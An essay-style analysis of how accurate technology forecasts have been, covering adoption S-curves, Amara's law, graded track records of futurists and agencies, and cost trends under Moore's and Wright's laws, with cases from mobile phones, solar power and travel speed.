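In 2018 Brooks offered a rule, which *the possible and the practical* (2018) quotes, for judging roughly how far away a technology is, though it gives no dates. If nobody has demonstrated the technology in a laboratory, it is a long way off. If only prototypes exist, it is "still distant". If people already use versions of it at scale and it mostly needs gradual refinement, it may become available fairly soon, though it can still fail if nobody wants it. The rule would have been good advice about flying cars in 1957, when very few existed, and its warning about demand applies to the Picturephone.

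Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. Hype spreads far faster. Brooks remembers no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but by the time he wrote they were on most of them. By his estimates, a well-engineered product typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale. He thinks people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between these scales, hearing of a laboratory result, believing the hype and expecting the economy to change within a few years.

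The fax and the microwave both fit Brooks's estimate for deployment if we start the clock at the right product. The fax became common in offices about twenty years after Xerox's desktop model, but it took six times as long counting from Caselli's service. The microwave took forty years from the first restaurant oven but only twenty from the countertop model. Brooks starts the clock at a "really solidly engineered product", and with hindsight we can choose whichever product gives a sensible answer. A forecaster in 1947 couldn't do that, because restaurants were already paying for Raytheon's oven and nothing about it showed that the twenty years hadn't started.

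His estimate of ten to twenty years for research has the same problem. Spencer went from heating food to a working oven in almost no time, but only because wartime radar had already produced the tube. The estimate is about right if it includes the radar research of the 1930s, but far too long if it starts from the idea of cooking with microwaves.

The wheeled hoverboard is a more serious problem for the claim that hardware is slow. Inventors came up with its current form in early 2013, Chinese factories were making it in volume in 2014, and in July 2016 American regulators announced a recall of more than 500,000 because the batteries could catch fire. That is very fast for a physical product. It combined motors, batteries and motion sensors that factories already made in bulk, and it ran on existing pavements. But half a million scooters is fewer than one for every 600 Americans, so Brooks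 could fairly reply that hoverboards never reached common use.

None of these devices reshaped the economy, so they can't test the fifty-year figure. Brooks's own examples include electricity in homes and the shipping container. The container is a debatable example, because the first modern container ship sailed in 1956 and ports had changed enormously well before 2006. A reader of his post asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks answered that everybody in his examples had also thought their time was different. His answer is a good reason to demand evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't rule one out.

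The distinction between the scales is more useful than the numbers attached to them. The numbers also give only the time a successful product takes, not the probability that a given product will succeed. Brooks mentions the hyperloop, a scheme for moving passengers through tubes at great speed. Its developers have all closed, so no deployment time applies to it.

### The S-curve and Amara's law

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the people or firms that could use it. It usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which gives a graph the shape of a stretched S. The simplest explanation is that people copy each other. Let F be the share of potential users who have adopted the technology so far, and suppose that non-users take it up when they come across users. The number of such encounters is proportional to F(1 − F), so

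dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

where r sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. The solution is the logistic curve,

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half of the potential users have adopted. The odds of being a user, F/(1 − F), grow by the same factor every year. With r = 0.3 a year, that factor is e^0.3, or about 1.35.

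This speed is realistic for a household appliance. Microwave ovens were in about 1% of American homes in 1971 and about 90% in 1997, and a logistic curve through those two points has r = 0.26 and a midpoint in the late 1980s.

We can compare the curve for r = 0.3 and m = 20 with a forecast by someone who knows that half of the users will have adopted the technology by year 20, but assumes that adoption rises by a steady 2.5 percentage points a year.

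| Year | Straight-line forecast | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 15 | 37.5% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 82% |
| 30 | 75% | 95% |

In year 10 the forecaster expects five times as many users as there are, and the technology looks like a flop. By year 30 the same forecast is 20 points too low. This is Amara's law, a saying credited to Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future in California: people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. (He was talking about effects rather than numbers of users, so the derivation assumes that the effects grow with use.)

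The two errors mirror each other because the line and the curve both look the same when the graph is rotated half a turn around the midpoint. The gap is widest when the curve climbs as fast as the line, at 2.5 points a year. This happens in about year 12, when the forecast is 22 points too high, and in about year 28, when it is 22 points too low.

The errors look different when we measure them in years. The forecaster expects 25% use in year 10, but it comes in year 16, so the forecast is six years too early. The forecaster also expects 75% use in year 30, but it comes in year 24, so the forecast is six years too late. The same forecast of the same technology can therefore be too early or too late, depending on the level of use a grader picks.

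All this assumes a forecaster who draws a straight line and gets the midpoint right. Other mistakes give other results. Someone who extends the growth in year 10, about 1.4 points a year, in a straight line will expect the technology to reach half of its users in year 43, which is 23 years too late. That person underestimates the technology from then on, without overestimating it first. Someone who instead extends the percentage growth, about 29% a year compounded continuously, will forecast more than 100% use before year 21. Amara's law describes one common mistake, but nothing in the mathematics requires every forecaster to make it.

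A larger limitation is that the equation assumes the curve will climb to 100%. Suppose a different product appeals to only one person in twenty. Its adoption follows the same kind of curve at the same speed, but levels off at 5%, with its midpoint in year 10. In year 5 it has reached 0.9% of people, while the successful product has reached 1.1%, a difference hardly any survey could detect. By year 30 the successful product has reached 95% of people and the other has reached 5%.

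Amara's law therefore covers only technologies that succeed. Early disappointment would also be expected if a product were going to fail, so the law is not in itself a reason for patience, though enthusiasts often cite it as one. AT&T's executives overestimated the Picturephone in the short run and would have overestimated it even more in the long run. Before applying the law to air taxis, a forecaster has to estimate the probability that they will spread at all, and the law cannot be used to estimate that.

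Successful technologies don't last forever either. Gale's fax machines were spreading quickly in 1989. He could have used the logistic equation to predict that growth would slow once most offices had one, but not that email would replace them.

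## How often graded forecasts came true on time

The results of past forecasts can help us estimate whether a promised technology will spread, or arrive at all. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov forecast that by 2014 ground travel would "increasingly take to the air a foot or two off the ground". Unlike Marty's hoverboard, this was a sincere forecast, and it was wrong. But Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, points out that Asimov also expected people to read documents and books on the screens of their telephones by 2014, which they did. Selecting examples like these can make forecasters look foolish or brilliant, so several researchers have collected large numbers of old forecasts and graded them.

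### Scores from 20% to 76%

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College, found the lowest accuracy rate. For his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, he reviewed dozens of studies by companies, business magazines and futurists, and found that only about 20% of their technology forecasts were accurate. Many of these were forecasts of markets. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, mentions a 1972 forecast that Goodyear's moving sidewalks would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. A forecast like that fails if the technology doesn't work, the product never goes on sale, or too few people buy it. Picture telephones and quadraphonic stereo were among the misses, and video recorders and microwaves were among the hits.

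In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. The share was about 80% in computers and communications, where costs were already falling steadily in 1967, and at most 50% in every other field.

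Eight judges gave each forecast a mark from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?") (Muehlhauser 2017). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that hadn't come true yet but still might. About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, which required an average mark of 2 or lower. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that computers would be used throughout business got one of the best marks, and their two forecasts of human hibernation got two of the worst.

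The 45% is a rough figure because this rule mixes whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If seven judges agree that a forecast came true and give it a 2, but the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If four judges are impressed enough to give it a 1 and the other four give it a 3 because they think it hasn't happened yet, the average is exactly 2 and it passes.

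Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser found a good reason to take this at face value in the book's shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the innovations on the main list must have been above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of them 90% and saw 45% come true would have a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Giving every item 50% would have scored much better, at 0.25.

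Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks this is a separate question from whether they knew anything, which seems right. Someone who names 100 specific inventions and gets 45 right has given readers useful information, even if the stated confidence was far too high. The information is more useful if those 45 weren't obvious in 1967, but nobody asked other experts at the time to rate the same list.

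Karnofsky had the consultancy Arb Research grade predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb went through 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and rated each prediction for difficulty as well as truth. Among predictions made at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases. Counting those cases as misses lowers the scores to 35%, 40% and 28%. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his successes were very easy, such as the prediction that nobody would have invented time travel.

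Arb's grades are a weak test of timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 clear-cut predictions were about technology, difficult and definitely dated, and 11 of them were right. Some predictions could also be read in more than one way. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come within much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because in context he seemed to mean travel for ordinary people.

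The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions much more favorably than outsiders did. By his count, 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. In 1999 he had made predictions for 2009 and for 2019. Karnofsky reports that outside graders found about as many true as false in the 2009 set. In the 2019 set, 52% were flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil and the outsiders didn't grade exactly the same list, so bias may not account for the whole gap. Still, a forecaster who grades his own work has the most freedom to decide what he meant, and an "essentially correct" prediction was still too early if the technology arrived after the predicted date.

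Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, report by far the highest score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked ten senior Army scientists to grade 81 statements about military technology in 2020 that five authors wrote between 1991 and 2000. The average accuracy score was 76%. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) still put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

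Kott and Perconti defined "entirely true" generously. A statement qualified if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They didn't require armies to have bought the system, because armies often wait for a war before doing so. That is a sensible choice for people who plan research, but it means that the 76% mostly measures working demonstrations. The Aerocar and the Picturephone would both have qualified. A third measure, which gives 89%, counts any forecast that pointed to a line of research that has made progress and still attracts money.

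Some of the graders' choices made the test harder to pass. They rewrote cautious statements such as "possible, if sufficient progress is made" as plain claims that the technology would be available, and they graded the list two years before the deadline. Twelve of the statements come from a thriller by Ralph Peters, which is a depiction rather than a forecast. Some statements also contradict each other, so they could not all be entirely right. One said that lasers on combat aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft by 2020, while another said that no ground or air platform would carry a laser weapon at all.

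### Trend lines, experts and random guesses

Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy is the most ambitious of these gradings, and the only one that measures errors in years. Mullins took forecasts from 16 long-range reports that governments, United Nations agencies and research groups published between 1964 and 2000. He could verify 435 of them and removed twelve with extreme errors, which left 423. Of these, 128 were about technology, and the rest were about population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Forty-seven of the technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

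A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the forecast date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. It failed if the event happened in 1995, so a failure in this study may mean that the event came earlier than forecast. For forecasts that gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range.

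Of the 423 forecasts, 152 (36%) succeeded. In another 84 cases, the event happened outside the window, and in the remaining 187 (44%), it had not happened as forecast. The table shows the results for the main methods.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened in the window | Happened outside it | Had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 38 (49%) | 14 | 26 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 15 (42%) | 10 | 11 |
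| Models | 107 | 41 (38%) | 22 | 44 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 40 (31%) | 24 | 64 |
| Expert judgment | 58 | 10 (17%) | 9 | 39 |

Mullins compares these rates with a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. This figure is based on an event being equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast in the sample (36 years) and the largest error (23 years). For a forecast of t years, the window is 1 + 0.6t years wide. If t is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 36, it averages 18.5, so the window averages 12.1 years, or about 21% of the 59 years.

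Expert judgment scored 17%, yet Mullins concludes that every method beats a guess. This misreads the statistical test, which assumes that a method is at least as good as guessing. The test rejects this assumption only if the method's score is so low that it would be very surprising if the assumption were true. A method with a true success rate of 21% would get ten or fewer right out of 58 about 30% of the time, so the experts' score is compatible with the assumption but doesn't show that it's true. Similarly, a coin that lands heads four times in ten tosses passes a test of "at least half heads", but this isn't evidence that the coin favors heads.

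The experts' ten successes are no evidence of skill, because someone guessing with a 21% success rate would get ten or more right about 80% of the time. The sample is also too small to tell whether the experts were better or worse than guessing, since a 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from roughly 10% to 29%. Quantitative trend analysis clearly did better than guessing. It had 38 successes in 78 forecasts, while a guesser would expect about 16 and would almost never get 38.

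A calculation error makes an appendix to the study seem to show that the experts did worse than guessing. The appendix puts the extreme errors back in, counts 9 successes out of 61, and gives a probability of 0.04, which is low enough to reject the original assumption by the usual standard. With a guess rate of 21%, the probability of 9 or fewer successes in 61 is about 0.15, which is too high to reject it.

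The benchmark is arguably unfair to the experts as well, because it assumes that every event happens at some point in the 59 years. Only 19 of the 58 events that the experts forecast had happened. Someone who picked dates at random for the same 58 events would be right about 21% of the time for those 19 and never for the others, or about 7% overall. The experts look much better compared with that 7%. But they also chose which events to forecast, and choosing events that don't happen is a forecasting failure too.

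Trend analysis clearly scored better than the experts, and the difference is too large to put down to luck. It is much less clear that the method explains the difference, because the two sets of forecasts come from different documents and cover different subjects. The expert forecasts come almost entirely from a 1964 RAND Corporation report. The quantitative trend forecasts come from three reports. In a NASA report on space, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 17 of 40 in a UN report on urban and rural populations and 2 of 10 in a UN report on agriculture. So trend analysis did about as badly on agriculture as RAND's experts did overall. A fair comparison would use expert and trend forecasts made in the same year on the same questions.

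Longer forecasts were easier to get right by chance in Mullins's study, because the window for success grew with the length of the forecast. It was 7 years wide for a ten-year forecast and 19 years wide for a thirty-year one, so by the study's own model a guess would succeed 12% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. Mullins found success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as a guess, while the longest did hardly better than one. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, including Mullins (2013), in which the success rate dropped from about 38% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. That study covered only technology and also used the 30% rule, so the rate fell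 even though longer forecasts had wider windows.

### Why the average error was close to zero

The *signed error* of a forecast is the actual date minus the forecast date, so it is positive when the technology came later than forecast. If forecasters usually name dates that are too early, the average signed error should be well above zero. In Mullins, it is within about a year and a half of zero for every method except expert judgment, and the average over all methods is about one year early. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early.

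The averages cover only the 236 forecasts that came true at some point, because a signed error needs an actual date. If a technology hadn't arrived when the forecasts were graded, nobody can measure yet how late it is, a problem statisticians call *censoring*. The averages therefore may not contradict Schnaars, who found that most technology forecasts failed and that they "fail big", or the outside gradings of Kurzweil.

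This can badly distort an average. Suppose a forecaster expects ten technologies to arrive in 2000. Four arrive, in 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2005, and the other six still haven't arrived when somebody grades the list at the end of 2018. The signed errors of the four that arrived are −5, −2, +2 and +5 years, which average zero, so the forecaster appears unbiased. Yet the other six are more than 18 years late. Even if all six arrived the day after the grading, the average error for the full list would be almost 11 years.

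Using the median instead of the average avoids much of the problem. If we rank the technologies from earliest to latest, the middle two, the fifth and sixth, still haven't arrived. The median error is therefore more than 18 years, regardless of when or whether the missing technologies arrive.

RAND's experts come close to this example. Of their 58 events, 39 had not happened. The 19 that had happened came about six years early on average, so the signed errors alone would make the experts look too pessimistic. With early years counted as negative, those 19 errors add up to about −119 years. Counting just seven of the other 39 events as 18 years late, as an event forecast for 2000 would be by 2018, would add 126 years and make the average positive.

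The same reasoning applies to the whole sample, though less strongly. If all 187 unrealized forecasts were further behind schedule than the 236 that came true, the middle forecast of the 423 would be the 212th, near the late end of those 236. The typical forecast would then be years late instead of on time.

That is an extreme assumption, because many of the 187 weren't late in any ordinary sense. One forecast was that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000. If growth averaged 3%, the forecast was wrong, but it can't come true later because the decade is over. Other forecasts were that something would stay the same, for example that most of the world's population would still live in Asia in 2000. When one of these failed, Mullins didn't look for a date. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were about technology, so such cases could make up a large share of the 187, but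 the study doesn't separate them.

The RAND forecasts are easier to interpret. One was that general immunization against viral and bacterial diseases would be available by 2000. If an invention like that hadn't arrived by its forecast date, the forecast was too optimistic.

Of the twelve events whose forecasts Mullins removed, nine came early and three came late, so the removals don't hide a pattern of late arrivals. Putting all twelve back would move the average from about one year early to nearly two. In five of the nine early cases, however, the event had already happened when the forecasters wrote. The largest error, 42 years, belongs to a 1964 forecast for 1984 of something that Mullins dates to 1942. This is probably the forecast that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon, which describes the bazooka of the Second World War, though RAND's experts presumably had something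 newer in mind. Errors like this are a reason to distrust some of the other very early arrivals, including those that stayed in the sample.

### What the choice of forecasts does to the score

Most of these scores don't measure overshoot directly, because "failed" can mean that a technology came early, late or never, or that the forecast got a quantity wrong. Kahn and Wiener's list is an exception. They expected each innovation by 2000, so an early arrival counted as a success, and almost all of the 55 or so failures were overshoots. Kott and Perconti's list also had a deadline, and 15 of its 81 statements scored below one half. These shares, about 55% and 19%, differ greatly, but neither is small. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, also gives the impression that futurists have been fairly good at judging what is technically feasible but often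 too optimistic about when.

The evidence shows that published technology forecasts often overshoot, but it doesn't give a base rate that a forecaster could apply to air taxis, because the score depends on the mix of subjects. Suppose a forecaster is right about computing 80% of the time and about everything else 40% of the time, which is compatible with the panel's marks for Kahn and Wiener. The forecaster's overall score would be 45% if one item in eight were about computing, and 60% if half were.

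The mix of subjects helps to explain the high military score. Nearly half of Kott and Perconti's statements are about sensing, communications, command or cyber warfare, and these averaged 87%. The statements about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65%. If only one statement in eight had been about the first group of subjects, the overall average would have been 68% instead of 76%. The mix accounts for about eight of the 31 percentage points between the military forecasts and Kahn and Wiener's. Much of the rest probably comes from a grading rule under which a tested prototype is enough.

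Most graders also have to throw out forecasts that are too vague to check. The remaining forecasts come from people who were willing to be precise, and precise forecasts are easier to get wrong. Mullins also couldn't establish what had happened for about 43% of the assessable forecasts, partly for lack of time. If events that happened are easier to document than events that didn't, the published success rates are too high, though nobody has checked this.

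The studies are also less independent than they look. Three of them include Kahn and Wiener's book. Albright's panel judged about 45% of the book's technology list correct, Mullins judged 12 of 32 forecasts from it correct (38%), and Schnaars included it in the survey that found 20% correct overall. Open Philanthropy paid for or published several of the gradings, and it selected Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigor, which should favor the forecasters. Karnofsky had a motive to find the record "fine", because he wanted to answer critics who said futurism's poor record was a reason to ignore his argument about advanced AI. He published the full results, including Heinlein's, and says other people could reasonably read them differently.

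A more basic limitation is that these collections consist almost entirely of forecasts that something will happen. Such a list can reveal forecasts that came too early, but it is unlikely to include someone who said a technology was fifty years away when it was only ten. Mullins's sample contains no forecasts that an event would *not* happen by a certain date. Kott and Perconti's has a couple, and they say they didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted.

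Kott and Perconti describe one small study that did include both kinds of forecast. In this 1981 exercise on mental health care, a panel expected nine developments to occur within thirty years and another nine not to. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right. Random guessing would do as well only about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 forecasts about one field can't settle whether optimists or skeptics make larger mistakes. As a rough guide to how a consistent skeptic would have done, someone who bet in 1967 against every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have won about 55 bets and lost 45, but would have lost roughly four out of five of the bets on computers and communications.

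## Why computing kept its dates and transport did not

Computers and communications were easier for Kahn and Wiener to forecast because the cost of electronics was already falling at a steady rate. They could estimate when a machine would become affordable without knowing who would build it or how.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. *Moore's law* now also has a more general meaning, which is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

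p(t) = p(0) · e^(−mt)

where p(t) is the cost after t years and m is the rate of improvement.

The older *Wright's law* dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then after ten doublings it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the first airplane's cost. The cost of the xth airplane is c(x) = c(1) · x^(−b), where b is about 0.32 for a 20% fall per doubling.

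Wright's law doesn't give a date on its own, because it ties cost to cumulative output rather than time. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many units, the cost falls to 11% of its starting level. That takes 20 years if cumulative output doubles every two years, but 50 if it doubles every five. If output grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = bg. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly steady growth in output for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied, so the two laws usually give similar dates. They still differ in what they imply for policy, because under Wright's law somebody has to buy the expensive early units before costs fall, while under Moore's law costs fall even if everyone waits.

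A fast trend also shortens the delays caused by a forecaster's other mistakes. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a product to sell once its main component is cheap enough, but the component has to cost half as much as they assumed. If the component's cost falls exponentially at a rate m per year, the product arrives ln 2/m years late. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated rates of improvement for 66 technologies, and the rates for four of them give very different delays.

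| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Delay from being wrong by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

This probably explains much of computing's good record. A forecaster in 1967 could badly misjudge how much computing power an airline or a bank would need and still miss the date by only a few years. Farmer and Lafond also found that the costs of fast-improving technologies vary more from year to year, so fast improvement doesn't fully protect a forecast.

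*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the predictions in MIT's *Technology Review*. The magazine picked breakthrough technologies poorly, and the paper suggests this was probably because it focused too much on new science. The paper recommends watching the steady improvement of components such as chips, which forecasters can use to work out when a product built from them will make economic sense.

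### How the trends did on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data available by some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so the choice of technology matters much more to a forecaster than the choice of law.

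The two laws can't be used to check each other either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast the errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount every year, plus a random shock that never wears off. If a forecaster estimates the trend from n yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error is

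(n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)

measured in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The h comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast, and the h²/n comes from getting the slope wrong. For a 20-year forecast this gives 200 with five yearly changes and 52 with sixteen. Since these are squared errors, having about three times as much data roughly halves the typical error.

They then made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no clear bias. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied, but there was much less data.

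These results have a serious selection problem. Farmer and Lafond used only 53 of their 66 technologies, because the other 13 hadn't clearly improved over the whole period. One of those 13 was nuclear electricity, which became two or three times as expensive in the United States after the first commercial plants. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out, and American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. The hindcasts are good evidence that a technology which keeps improving does so fairly predictably, but much weaker evidence that a given technology will keep improving.

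Experts did worse than the trends in a direct comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Meng and colleagues (2021), compared old forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The ranges from Moore's and Wright's laws contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer to it. Both methods forecast the same things, unlike in Mullins. The experts' ranges were too narrow, which is a familiar problem. Retrospective reviews find many experts seriously overconfident, according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, by Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021).

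But in almost every case, the forecasts from both experts and models underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a trend fitted to earlier years would miss. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar modules has since underestimated progress too. It had the price falling from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents per watt.

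None of this helps much with a technology that has hardly been on sale, such as an air taxi, because there is no cost history to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses the history of similar technologies instead. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, which they judge more reliably than future costs. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The forecaster still has to decide what to count as output. *The structure of technological learning* shows that the same learning rate can give quite different costs for hydrogen equipment, depending for example on whether factories in one region learn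 from those in another.

### Mobile phones and solar panels

The most famous underestimate is a forecast of mobile phone use. According to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution*, AT&T commissioned the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to forecast the number of American users in 2000. McKinsey predicted 900,000, but the actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. The country already had two million users by 1988, so it passed McKinsey's figure at least 12 years before the forecast date.

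The story may be wrong about who made the forecast. In the mid-1990s, two business professors, Sheth and Sisodia, attributed the same 900,000 figure to AT&T's own Bell Labs, and neither account reproduces the original document. Time's *In 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market would be* provides better evidence. It describes a trade magazine article from November 1980 with Motorola's own projections. Motorola expected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. It isn't clear whether that means users or sales, and the 109 million figure covers the whole country. But even if those ten markets had only a tenth of the country's users, Motorola's number was too low by a factor of about 50.

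Later forecasters had real sales to look at and still guessed low, according to American Heritage.

| Forecaster | Year made | Year forecast | Users forecast | Actual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fortune* | 1984 | 1989 | 1 million | 3.5 million |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette | 1990 | 2000 | 56–67 million | 109 million |
| Herschel Shosteck Associates | 1994 | 2004 | 60–90 million | 182 million |

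Most of these forecasters assumed that ordinary people would not want a mobile phone and would not be able to afford one. The second mistake was easier to avoid, because a handheld phone is largely made of chips. Sheth and Sisodia report that its price fell from about $4,000 to under $100 in a decade. Anyone who applied Moore's law to the phone in 1980 would have expected a large fall in price, but would still have had to guess how many people would buy one.

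However, forecasts of when service would start were too early. In 1973 *Popular Science* wrote that New York could have a Motorola cellular system by 1976 if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved. AT&T, which had first asked for the radio frequencies in 1958, opened the first commercial service in Chicago in October 1983. Forecasters therefore expected cellular service to go on sale sooner than it did, but to become common later than it did. They couldn't predict from the trend in chip prices how long the FCC would take.

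Solar power is a longer-running case. The central scenario in the 2018 edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, published annually by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, had annual solar installations declining to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed about 135 GW in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021), and roughly 600 GW in 2024. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the outlooks since 1993, in which even the most progressive scenarios had far too little solar. But pv magazine also reports that the outlooks were largely accurate about total energy demand.

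The IEA says its scenarios show what would follow from particular policies and aren't forecasts. That defense holds for the 90 GW figure, which isn't a forecast by the definition used here. But the agency also makes short-term forecasts. In 2021 it expected 162 GW of installations in 2022, and the world installed about 240 GW.

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the scenarios went wrong. Each new outlook started from the latest level of annual installations and held it roughly constant. Under Wright's law, this assumption helps to justify itself, because when total capacity doubles slowly, panels get cheaper slowly and demand has little reason to grow. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018 and was adding about 100 GW a year. At that pace, the total takes five years to double and another ten to double again. If installations instead grow by 30% a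 year, both doublings together take about six years. strategy+business' *Why Don’t We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* points out that finance and policy also reinforce growth, because a bigger industry attracts cheaper loans and can lobby for subsidies. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* reports that the IEA eventually made a major update to its assumptions about financing costs, which significantly raised its solar projections.

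### A line from the horse to the Moon

Transport once had a trend that looked just as good. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists railroads and cars, along with computers, among the technologies whose success surprised people. George Stephenson's *Rocket* reached about 30 miles per hour in 1829. German electric railcars passed 125 in 1903, Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles per hour returning from the Moon in May 1969. From the *Rocket* to Apollo 10, the record grew by an average of nearly 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years. Nobody has gone much faster since. If the record had kept growing at the earlier rate, somebody in 2026 could travel at about 380,000 miles per hour and reach the Moon in under 40 minutes.

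Many people in the 1960s expected travel to keep getting faster. More than 93,000 people joined Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon. American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing gave its 747 a raised cockpit partly so that the plane could carry freight once faster aircraft had taken its passengers. But Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and only 14 of the British and French Concordes entered airline service. The last one retired in 2003. Airliners today cruise slightly slower than the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

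Physics explains part of the difference between computing and transport. Making a transistor smaller also made it cheaper and reduced the energy it used. Making an airplane faster raises its cost and energy use, because air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed and shock waves add more drag near the speed of sound. Designers can't compensate by shrinking the airplane as they shrank transistors, because it still has to fit its passengers.

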